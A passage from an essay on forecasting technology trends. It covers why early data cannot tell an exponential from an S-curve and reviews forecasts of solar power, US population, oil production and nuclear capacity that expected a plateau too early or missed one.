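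Kurzweil explains this with a feedback loop. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, so knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, and computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. That gives exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises.

The loop assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest that they do for chips, where steady growth took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The sample is also small and selective. Five paradigms contain only four handovers, and a list of famous machines leaves out the approaches that failed. Airspeed seems to be a counterexample to Kurzweil's claim that his law "applies to all of technology", since the record had already stood for 25 years when he wrote that.

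Theodore Modis, a physicist who estimates that he has fitted more than 15,000 S-curves, thinks the overall curve is also a logistic. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he argues that a large S-curve can be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones, so a run of successful paradigms could be the lower half of one large S-curve. He also calculated that successive curves join most smoothly when the new one is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. At the growth rate in the worked example, the curves would be 5.7 years apart, close to the five years assumed there.

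The examples in that article are Microsoft's revenue and the number of American Nobel laureates, neither of which measures a technology's performance. To argue against Kurzweil, Modis used lists of turning points in the history of the universe and took shorter gaps between them to mean faster growth in complexity. He concluded that this growth follows a large logistic curve and will slow. However, choosing the turning points takes a lot of judgement, and recent events may crowd such lists simply because people know more about them.

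Modis and Kurzweil both assume that a growth curve already allows for the kinds of disruption that occurred in its past data. When marketers asked Modis what would happen to his forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had done so many times during the period his data covered. Kurzweil treats paradigm shifts in the same way. He also accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but expects growth to stay well short of that limit this century. The two disagree about how far away the overall ceiling is, and a long run of new technologies successfully taking over from old ones is compatible with either view.

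In a study of 14 technologies in four markets, published in 2005, the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis questioned whether individual technologies follow S-curves. They found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, and others never crossed in performance, whereas the usual account says that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and ends up ahead.

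Sood and Tellis give lighting as an example. Gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. Then, after almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in front. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve during the flat stretch would have concluded that the technology had reached its limit. Sood, James and colleagues later based a forecasting model called Step And Wait on this pattern, in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012).

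A whole field can improve smoothly even when single technologies improve in irregular jumps, if the field depends on many of them. Suppose performance grows tenfold every five years on average, and improvements arrive at random. If each improvement is a tenfold breakthrough, there is a 37% chance that none arrives in a given five-year period. If the same growth comes from an average of 100 improvements of 2.3% each, there is about an 87% chance that the five-year gain falls between 7-fold and 14-fold. A smooth trend is therefore some evidence that progress doesn't depend on a few big breakthroughs. But this reasoning requires the improvements to be independent, and many small ones can stop together if they share a cause, as gains in clock speed did.

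### Forecasting the next arrival

New technologies usually exist for some time before they affect a trend. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, six years before a jet took the official airspeed record. In the worked example, a technology takes five years after it arrives to get halfway up its curve. A forecaster who knows what engineers are developing can therefore often see about one technology ahead.

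Listing candidates for the next technology is easier than picking the one that will succeed. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and named three-dimensional circuits as the next paradigm, but he also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing as possibilities. A candidate that works also needs funding, and 22 years after the X-43A flew with a scramjet engine, no crewed aircraft uses one.

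The old trend is a poor guide to how quickly the new technology will improve. The land speed record is an even more extreme case than the airspeed record. AI Impacts (2019) found that the land speed record rose by 1.8 mph a year in the years just before the first jet-propelled car appeared, and by 164 mph a year afterwards.

Beyond the technologies already in development, a forecaster can rely only on the average rate of past breakthroughs, and there are usually very few from which to estimate it. If breakthroughs come at random, four past ones give the rate only to within about 50% either way. Even if the rate is known exactly, the range of likely outcomes is wide. Suppose breakthroughs that each bring a tenfold gain arrive at random, once every five years on average. There is then a 14% chance of none in the next ten years. Over 20 years, there is about an 80% chance of between two and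 six, for a total gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart engineer could have predicted that the airspeed record would stop rising from the limits of the engines, and a smart economist from the lack of anyone willing to pay for better ones. That is probably right for the aircraft of the 1970s, whose engines were well understood. Such predictions are much harder in a field where nobody knows what the next technology will be, because the engineer has no design to analyse and the economist has no price to compare with demand.

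## Can early data tell an exponential from a sigmoid?

Early data usually can't tell an exponential from a sigmoid. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 1,000. An exponential with the same start and initial growth rate reaches 50 after about 5.6 years. The logistic curve is then at 47.7, only about 5% lower, and measurement errors of 10% would hide the difference. Yet a logistic curve takes only about 4.2 of its initial doubling times to rise from 5% of its ceiling to its inflection point, which is just over four years in this example.

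In practice the gap is even harder to see, because the forecaster has to estimate the initial growth rate from the same data. If she fits an exponential to the logistic curve's yearly values from year 0 to year 6, the fitted growth rate is slightly too low, and the fitted curve is within 2% of all seven values. If each measurement had an independent error of 10%, she would need about 420 measurements over those six years, instead of seven, to detect the bend at two standard errors.

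The table continues the example. The last column shows roughly which ceilings a logistic fit typically could not rule out at 95% confidence, given one measurement a year with errors of about 10%.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Gap | Ceilings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 6% | 120 or more |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% | 230 or more |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% | 370 or more |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 34% | 530 to 6,400 |
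| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% | 650 to 1,900 |

In year 8 the quantity has reached a fifth of its ceiling, and the data still fit an exponential with no ceiling. The forecaster can rule out an exponential in year 9, one year before the inflection point. Even then, the data fit ceilings from about half the true value to six times as much.

An early logistic curve falls short of its matching exponential by a fraction of about x/K, where x is the current level and K is the ceiling. To estimate K, the forecaster in effect divides x by this shortfall, which is small and hard to measure accurately. At x = 50, a shortfall of 5% implies a ceiling of 1,000, but 8% implies 625, 2% implies 2,500, and zero implies no ceiling. When x/K is negligible, K has almost no effect on the curve, and *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concludes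 that early data cannot determine it. Statisticians call such a parameter non-identifiable.

### The form of the slowdown is unknown too

So far the forecaster has known that the curve is logistic. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues argue that she usually has no right to assume this. They write a sigmoid as

dx/dt = r·x·H(x)

where r is the initial growth rate and H(x) is a damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. For a logistic curve, H(x) = 1 − x/K. Early data give a good estimate of r because H is still close to 1. But the ceiling is the point where H reaches zero, and the inflection point is where x·H(x) is largest. Both depend on how H behaves at values of x that nobody has yet observed, so the forecaster has to guess the form of H as well as its parameters.

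In one of their examples, H stays at 1 until x is half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero. Growth is purely exponential up to the inflection point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from one of a million.

Less extreme differences matter as well. Suppose a forecaster somehow knows that growth has slowed by exactly 5% by the time x reaches 50. For the Richards curves described earlier, H(x) = 1 − (x/K)^ν, and the implied ceiling depends enormously on the shape parameter ν:

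| ν | Ceiling | Level at the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 8,900 |
| 1 (logistic) | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 224 | 129 |

Forecasters have practical reasons to expect unfamiliar forms of damping. The first people to buy a new product are often enthusiasts, and their behaviour may reveal nothing about how many other people will want it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues simulated this with two disease outbreaks in a population made up of a small group and a much larger one. The outbreaks differed in how many people were immune and how long infections took to develop, but their case counts were the same for 18 days before diverging sharply.

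Collecting more data doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how growth slows. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) fits a logistic model to simulated growth that follows a different rule for how crowding slows it. With more observations, the estimates of the initial growth rate settle on wrong values, which vary with the starting conditions. A more flexible model, which estimates the crowding rule from the data, gives ranges that contain the true rate. Those ranges narrow more slowly because the model allows for uncertainty about the rule.

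### How much of the curve is enough?

Simulations can show how much data a logistic fit needs when growth is in fact logistic. In the blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook generated 16 points at random times along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. His software failed to find a best fit with data from only the first 12% of the climb, and also with data up to the inflection point. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 when the data extended to 88% of the ceiling, and from 0.90 to 1.18 when the data extended to 95%.

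This is a harsh test of early data because the errors are the same size all along the curve, so at the earliest times they are about seven times as large as the quantity itself. Modis and his colleague Alain Debecker ran a much larger study, of about 35,000 fits to simulated data, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the truth, with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives the confidence as 95% for what seems to be the same case.

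The rule is hard to use for forecasting, because the forecaster must know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve. She could use the fitted ceiling instead, but Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues report that early fits are biased and tend to put it at about twice the current level. The curve then looks half complete, so the rule can appear to be met when the real ceiling is many times higher.

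The estimated date of the inflection point has a similar bias. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as new cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the latest forecast. A forecaster using this method would have repeatedly predicted that growth was about to slow.

Modis also warns that logistic fits are biased towards a low ceiling, and that errors in the data make the bias worse. He corrects for it by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he notes was within the expected error.

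Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, tested a logistic model with an extra parameter that lets early growth be slightly slower than exponential. They generated 500 simulated epidemic datasets for each combination of noise level and record length. The growth rate could be estimated well before the peak in new cases, which is the inflection point of the cumulative total. Even a loose estimate of the epidemic's final size, with the top of the 95% range less than ten times the bottom, generally required data from near or after the peak. With noisier data, uncertainty about the final size sometimes increased as growth began to slow, and it fell sharply only once the data extended past the peak.

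### Epidemics as a test

Epidemics are useful for testing these methods on real data, because cumulative cases often follow an S-curve and forecasters learn the outcome within months. But governments intervene, so a forecast can fail because conditions changed.

Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases between 4 and 20 March 2020, varying the first and last dates of the data. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means the curve passes through every point, but the curves levelled off at very different totals. Dropping the most recent days changed the forecasts more than dropping the earliest ones.

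They then replaced the last data point with random values that differed from it by about 20%, a plausible error given how much testing varied. This could change the forecast of total infections by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts varied less for Italy, where the epidemic was further along, than for France or Britain. The confidence ranges from the individual French fits were about as narrow as the lines on the chart, so they did not reflect this uncertainty.

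Better-known forecasts failed too. *Sigmoids behaving badly* describes a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model and machine learning to predict that the pandemic would peak in late October, with 14.12 million total infections worldwide. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times that.

Data can sometimes show that growth is slower than exponential well before they show where it will end. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, used a model with no ceiling:

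dC/dt = r·C^p

Here C is the cumulative number of infected farms. Growth is exponential if p = 1 and slower if p is less than 1. With 10 days of data, the 95% range for p was about 0.5 to 1.0, so exponential growth was still possible. With 20 to 30 days, p was about 0.6 and the range was clearly below 1. New cases peaked on day 43, so the slowdown was detectable about three weeks before the peak.

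At p = 0.6, the cumulative total eventually grows in proportion to time to the power 2.5, which is far slower than an exponential but never levels off. The model gave useful forecasts ten days ahead, while the exponential model's forecasts got steadily worse. To forecast the period around and after the peak, Shanafelt and colleagues had to switch to a model with a ceiling, and even that missed part of the epidemic's long tail. Bans on moving livestock, which began about two weeks into the data, may have partly caused the slowdown.

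A slight departure from exponential growth can cause a large forecast error. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) simulates epidemics with p = 0.96, where p = 1 is exponential growth, starting from one case with r = 0.4 per day. Without random variation, the paper's equation gives about 217 cases after 15 days and 18,000 after 30. An exponential through the same day-0 and day-15 counts gives 47,000 on day 30, 2.6 times as many.

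Spain's first COVID-19 wave shows why a visible slowdown does not prove that a peak is approaching. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, built a model in which lockdown puts people out of reach of infection, but some keep leaving confinement. In the model, growth slows whenever a lockdown begins. If the lockdown is strict enough, active cases then peak and fall. If it is too weak, growth continues at a slower exponential rate until too few people are left to infect. Logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent this second outcome because they always level off.

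With data up to 29 March, the model gave only a 26% chance that the measures would bring the epidemic to a peak. The peak came around 18 April, but the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Even at the peak, the model could predict little about how the epidemic would end. With data up to three weeks after the peak, its estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

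Castro and colleagues also tested the model on artificial data with no errors and still found a wide range of possible futures. They conclude that better data are necessary but not sufficient. However, their fitting method allowed for errors in the data, so this result doesn't show that a forecaster who knew the data were exact would be equally uncertain.

Forecasts improve greatly around the inflection point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* studies the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which levelled off and then escalated again in late April. The second wave's turning point came on 24 May. The fitted final total was 223 cases using data up to 25 May and 249 using data up to 6 June, so the earlier estimate was about 10% too low. But the turning point could not be detected until a week after it happened, and a curve fitted only to the first wave would have missed the second entirely.

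### Why a high R² is not evidence of shape

R² compares a curve's errors with those of a horizontal line drawn at the average of the data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the curve) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² measures how much better a fit matches the data than a horizontal line does. A horizontal line fits poorly when a quantity has grown a hundredfold, so almost any rising curve gets an R² close to 1. In the worked example, a straight line fitted to the exact logistic values for years 0 to 10 on a logarithmic scale has an R² of 0.996, even though the growth rate has halved by year 10 and the quantity is about to level off.

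Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, found the same weakness in simulations of drug and biochemical data. In some cases the evidence favoured the true model over a rival by a factor of 500, yet R² differed only in the third to fifth decimal place. AICc and BIC, which compare how probable the data are under each model and penalise models with more parameters, did better. But no measure of past fit can distinguish two curves that differ only in the future.

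A more useful check is to leave out the last few data points, fit the curve again and see how far the forecast moves. Faranda and colleagues recommend this, along with adding random errors to the last point and reporting the full range of resulting forecasts. If removing two points changes the estimated ceiling tenfold, the data have not determined it. A stable forecast is less informative, because the assumed shape may still be wrong.

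### What does help

An independent estimate of the ceiling helps most. In the worked example, suppose the forecaster knows from other evidence that the curve is logistic with a ceiling of 1,000. With the same seven measurements up to year 6, she can then predict the date of the inflection point to within about five months. If the true ceiling is twice her estimate, the inflection point comes only one doubling time later than she predicted, so even a rough independent estimate is useful.

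Similar cases that have finished growing can suggest how fast growth starts and how it slows. *Sigmoids behaving badly* tests the value of knowing the growth rate, using five noisy points from before the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the method started by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, a range centred on the right answer. The standard deviation also rose from 0.14 to 0.19. If that measures the spread between trials, knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias but did not make a typical single estimate more accurate.

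Measuring more than one quantity can also help. Karami and colleagues estimated how quickly people became infectious and how quickly they recovered. Their estimates improved greatly when they used counts of infectious and recovered people as well as new cases, rather than new cases alone. Similarly, a technology forecaster could also track a scarce input, like the chips in the earlier bottleneck example.

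If no outside estimate is available, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, because early fits are usually too low. They say this depends on how the damping grows. In the Richards example with ν = 2, a forecaster who assumed a logistic curve would estimate a ceiling of 1,000 when the true ceiling was 224, so the estimate would not be a lower bound.

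Finally, a forecaster can check whether the proportional growth rate is falling by comparing growth over separate periods, which need to be long. In the worked example, average growth is about 7% slower between years 4 and 8 than between years 0 and 4, but if she calculates this from three measurements with 10% errors, the standard error of the estimated slowdown is about 9 percentage points. If growth has clearly slowed, she can reject a constant exponential. As in the foot-and-mouth epidemic, she still needs other evidence to say where growth will stop.

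## Which past forecasts expected a plateau too early, and which missed one?

Even forecasters who knew much more about a technology than its growth curve have predicted plateaus too early or missed them. For about two decades, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the growth of solar power would soon level off. In 1975, two analysts writing in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expected nuclear power to grow 39-fold by 2000, but it grew about fourfold.

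### Solar power

Every year the IEA publishes the World Energy Outlook, a set of scenarios for the world's energy supply over the following decades. The table compares solar projections from four editions with what happened. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor.

| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW by 2020 |
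| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | 180 GW by January 2015, over 2,000 GW by 2024 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions below the 2013 level (about 40 GW) until at least 2035 | 452 GW added in 2023, 595 GW in 2024 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 664 GW added in 2025 |

The 2000 projection appears in Energy Bulletin, the 2010 and 2015 projections in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* (2015), and the 2018 projection in pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The figures for additions from 2023 to 2025 are from the industry association SolarPower Europe, as reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

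Yearly additions are the slope of total capacity. If they stay flat, the total rises in a straight line, as a sigmoid does around its inflection point. The 2015 and 2018 editions therefore placed solar capacity's inflection point at about their own publication dates. Logistic fits to a growing epidemic make the same mistake, but the IEA used a simulation, its World Energy Model, rather than a fitted curve. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the IEA's description of the model as "a large-scale simulation tool" developed over more than 20 years to replicate how energy markets work.

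The IEA says these projections were never forecasts. In its answers to questions about *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), it explains that the central scenario models the consequences of policies governments have already announced, without predicting later ones. Solar power grew faster than projected, according to the agency, because governments adopted stronger policies, as China did after 2007. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, made the same argument to journalists in 2015, adding that the solar figures in the agency's scenario with strong climate policy were "on the dot".

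But Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that unchanged policies should not have produced flat annual installations. If existing policies had driven a decade of growth, keeping them in place should have brought more. Solar panels also get 20–25% cheaper each time the total quantity ever made doubles. The world had about 500 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2018, so adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would multiply the total by five. Those 2.3 doublings would cut the cost of panels by 40–50%, yet annual purchases in the scenario don't rise as the price falls. Koomey suspects that the model also limited how much solar power a grid could take. He and his colleagues had found such limits for wind in a US government model, but he had no direct evidence of them in the IEA's model.

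The projections gave too little weight to a feedback loop. New installations made panels cheaper, which led to more installations and made them less expensive for governments to support. Policies probably became stronger partly because panels became cheaper, so holding policy fixed biased every edition's projection downward. The IEA has since changed some of its assumptions. According to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'*, the 2020 edition revised its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, which significantly raised expected growth.

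A plateau may now have arrived. SolarPower Europe reports that solar additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects a 14% fall in 2026, from 634 GW to 547 GW, the first in more than a decade. Counts for 2025 differ, and the total in PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* is between the IEA's figure and SolarPower Europe's. In December 2025, the research firm BloombergNEF predicted a slight first fall, to 649 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). It cut that figure to 556 GW on 30 November 2026.

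China accounts for most of the fall. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's estimate that the country will install 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW in 2025. The Chinese government has stopped guaranteeing fixed payments to new solar farms, which must now compete on price. Several large markets also have more solar power at midday than they can use.

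The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect annual additions to grow again from 2027, but only to about their 2025 level by 2030 (632 GW and 658 GW respectively). *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports a six-year total that averages 600 GW a year. If these forecasts are right, solar capacity passed its inflection point around 2025, and annual additions will level off as the IEA projected in 2018, but at about seven times the level it projected then.

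### The population of the United States

In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed used a much simpler method. They fitted a logistic curve to the 13 US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million people. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the curve with the next three censuses, then fitted a new one to all 16. The table adds later counts from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. All figures are in millions.

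| Year | Curve from 1920 | Curve from 1940 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

The forecast was close for 20 years. It was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. The population then rose above the curve and passed the supposed ceiling in about 1967. The 2020 census counted 331 million people, 68% more than the ceiling. Alaska and Hawaii, which the original curve left out, account for less than 1% of that total.

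Pearl and Reed's curve has both biases that Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues found in early logistic fits. Its ceiling was about twice the latest count, and its inflection point fell in 1914, four years after the last census it used. A forecaster using Modis and Debecker's rule of thumb would have had little warning. The data covered 47% of the fitted curve and were far more accurate than the rule requires, so the forecaster might have expected the ceiling to be wrong by little more than 20%.

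Pearl and Reed had assumed that the land's capacity to support people was fixed, and said the curve would hold only if there was "no serious or cataclysmic alteration of the conditions" under which the population had grown. Growth slowed to 7% over the 1930s, during the Depression and after Congress had restricted immigration. Pearl and colleagues didn't know whether this was a fluctuation or a new trend. They lowered the ceiling to 184 million "as a token of good faith" and promised to report back after the 1950 census, but Pearl died five days before the article appeared.

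The slowdown was temporary. Growth rose to 15% in the 1940s and over 18% in the 1950s, as births surged after the war. By Yule's argument, such a rise rules out a single logistic curve. The capacity, which the model treats as fixed, also rose because farmers learned to grow far more food on the same land. The logistic fitted to the counts up to 2000 on the Texas A&M page gives a ceiling of 443 million, which is no more trustworthy than the first two ceilings.

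Pearl and Reed's condition serves the same purpose as the IEA's assumption of stated policies. Both are reasonable ways to define a scenario, but they make it hard to prove the forecaster wrong. Someone planning schools or power stations also needs to know how likely the condition is to hold, and neither forecast included that probability.

The United Nations has made the same mistake as the IEA, but with falling birth rates. Astral Codex Ten plots the UN's successive projections for countries with this trend. Each time, the UN expected the decline to slow, but it continued at about the same rate. Birth rates cannot fall below zero, so the decline must slow eventually, though that limit is little help in predicting when. The UN's statistical model allows for very low fertility to recover, as it had in some European countries, but other countries did not recover when predicted. South Korea's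 decline may have ended in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's continue.

### US oil production

Unlike Pearl and Reed, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, had an independent estimate of the ceiling. In March 1956 he told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production was still rising at the time, and it had doubled every 8.7 years between 1880 and 1930.

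Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, reasoned that yearly production from a finite deposit must begin and end at zero, and that the area under the production curve cannot exceed the recoverable oil. The total extracted so far therefore follows an S-curve of some kind, with the recoverable oil as its ceiling. If yearly production has a single peak, the S-curve's inflection point comes at the time of that peak.

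Hubbert based his ceiling on geologists' surveys, adjusted upwards to 130 billion barrels on land and 20 billion offshore. Companies had already extracted about 52 billion. He drew the rest of the curve by hand and found that production had to peak around 1965 to leave room for a long decline. Adding another 50 billion barrels, eight times the size of the East Texas oil field, delayed the peak only to about 1970. As in the earlier logistic example, a large error in the ceiling caused only a small error in the date.

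US oil production did peak in 1970, then fell for 38 years. Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023) reports a drop from 3.5 billion barrels a year to 1.8 billion in 2008. Production then rose again and passed the 1970 record in 2018. By 2019 it was more than 13 times what Hubbert's main curve showed for that year and more than six times what his higher curve showed. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion for the year, and forecasts slightly more for 2026.

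Hubbert's curve was inaccurate even while he was famous for it. It gave the right date for the peak but set the ceiling too low. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* reports that the higher version peaked at 3 billion barrels a year, and actual output in 1970 was almost a fifth above that. IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* notes that output in 2000 was 2.3 times the forecast. By 2021 companies had extracted 239 billion barrels, compared with 200 billion in Hubbert's higher estimate.

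Hubbert's ceiling covered only oil that companies could recover with the methods of 1956, about a third of what was underground. He knew that methods would improve. He expected this to soften the decline after the peak but not to move the peak itself, since better recovery methods took effect slowly. That was a sound argument for the next 10 or 15 years. After 2008, however, companies brought a different kind of deposit into large-scale production. By drilling sideways through shale and cracking it with fluid at high pressure, they could extract oil from rock that had been too dense for oil to flow through. (The "oil shale" that Hubbert counted separately is a different resource, a rock that yields oil only when heated.)

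Hubbert's own paper included evidence that oil production can peak more than once. Discoveries in Illinois began in about 1905, and production peaked within a few years, then declined for decades. In 1937 companies began exploring with seismographs, which could find oil under the glacial sediment that covers most of the state. Production peaked again in 1940, at about four times the first peak, according to Deming. Hubbert predicted a third cycle for Illinois, but drew a single peak for the whole country.

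Deming's conclusion that a forecast from a single curve had "little to no predictive validity" is too harsh for the first half-century. Getting the date of a peak right 14 years ahead, and the direction of the following 38 years, is useful to planners. The failure came from treating the limit of one set of methods as the limit of the resource. Hubbert's forecast for natural gas failed in the same way. He expected production to peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970, but the EIA reports 39 trillion for 2025.

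### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a clear case of growth that stopped when the trend looked firm. World capacity rose from 7 GW in 1965 to 92 GW in 1975, an average of 29% a year. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm forecast a "most likely" capacity of 3,600 GW in 2000 and a maximum of 5,300 GW. Actual capacity that year was about 350 GW.

Goodman and Krymm combined estimates from national experts in the industrialised countries, market surveys of developing countries and the official plans of communist states. Simply extending the past growth rate of 29% for another 25 years would have given about 56,000 GW. Their forecast implied average growth of about 16% a year, little more than half the previous rate, and was still ten times too high. American forecasts were no more accurate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites an official projection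 of 1,200 GW in the United States by 2000, but the country had only 98 GW that year.

Goodman and Krymm had good economic reasons for optimism about nuclear power. The price of oil had quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. They calculated that a nuclear station would save enough on fuel to repay its extra construction cost within three or four years. They considered whether uranium would run out and concluded that engineering was the tighter constraint. They also found that cutting fossil fuel prices by a third would hardly change the forecast.

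But expensive energy also reduced the demand for electricity. Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues report in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power* that consumption in industrialised countries grew by about 7% a year before the oil crisis and about 3% afterwards. Over 25 years, 7% growth multiplies demand by 5.4 and 3% growth by 2.1, so slower demand accounts for a factor of roughly 2.6 in the tenfold error. In 1973, forecasters in France expected the country to consume 750 terawatt-hours in 2000. Global Chance puts the actual figure at 430.

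The remaining factor of about four came from nuclear power's share of the market. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear power to provide close to 40% of the world's generating capacity. They listed most of the obstacles that prevented this: high interest rates, construction delays, licensing, public opposition and the risk of accidents. They also wrote that several of these could not yet be quantified, and their maximum case removed the constraints specific to nuclear power. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 then made public opposition much stronger. US utilities cancelled 138 planned reactors, more than the 103 operating in the country when Global Chance made the comparison.

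Forecasts of nuclear capacity were already falling before either accident. Goodman and Krymm's own article lists successive forecasts of what American capacity would be in 1980. They rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW by 1974, even though oil had become far more expensive. Actual capacity in 1980 was just over 50 GW. By that year the IAEA had cut its world forecast for 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, and Semenov and colleagues show that it cut about another 300 GW between 1980 and 1987.

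Installed capacity gave much less warning, because a reactor takes years to build. World capacity grew by almost 10% a year from 1975 to the end of 1988, when it reached 311 GW, and then by only about 1% a year until 2000. Much of the growth in the 1980s came from reactors that utilities had ordered in the 1970s, much as performance in the earlier worked example kept rising for years after the last new technology arrived. A forecaster who tracked orders and cancellations would have seen the plateau coming about a decade earlier than one who tracked installed capacity.

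Nuclear growth could resume, since neither physical limits nor a fuel shortage ended it. But World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* puts the IEA's latest projection under stated policies at 784 GW in 2050, about a fifth of what Goodman and Krymm expected half a century earlier.

### Why chosen cases give no error rate

Selected examples can support either side of an argument about plateaus. Astral Codex Ten's "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", which includes the solar and birth-rate projections, lists only plateaus that forecasters expected too early. A writer on the other side could list plateaus that forecasters missed, such as those in nuclear power, processor clock speeds and the airspeed record. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would show how often forecasters make each mistake, because nobody has counted the forecasts left off the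 lists.

Successful forecasts are especially likely to be missing, because few people share charts of them. According to pv magazine, a review of every World Energy Outlook published from 1993 to 2022 found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, even though the same volumes underestimated solar power.

The number of failed forecasts can also mislead. A chart of the IEA's solar projections shows a dozen or more wrong lines, but the IEA reused most of its assumptions from one edition to the next, so the lines are closer to one repeated mistake than to a dozen independent tests of whether forecasters expect plateaus too early.

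Whether a forecast looks right also depends on when someone checks it. Pearl and Reed's curve was almost perfect in 1930 but badly wrong by 1970. According to Deming, the US National Academy of Sciences called Hubbert's theory a "mathematical proof" in 1990. Oil production passed its old peak in 2018. If solar additions stay near 600 GW a year, a forecast that extended the exponential from 2023 will look as wrong in 2035 as the IEA's forecasts do now.

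To estimate an error rate, researchers have to choose forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, and score them all at the same time horizon. Researchers try to do this with backtests across many technologies.

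## What do backtests across many technologies show?

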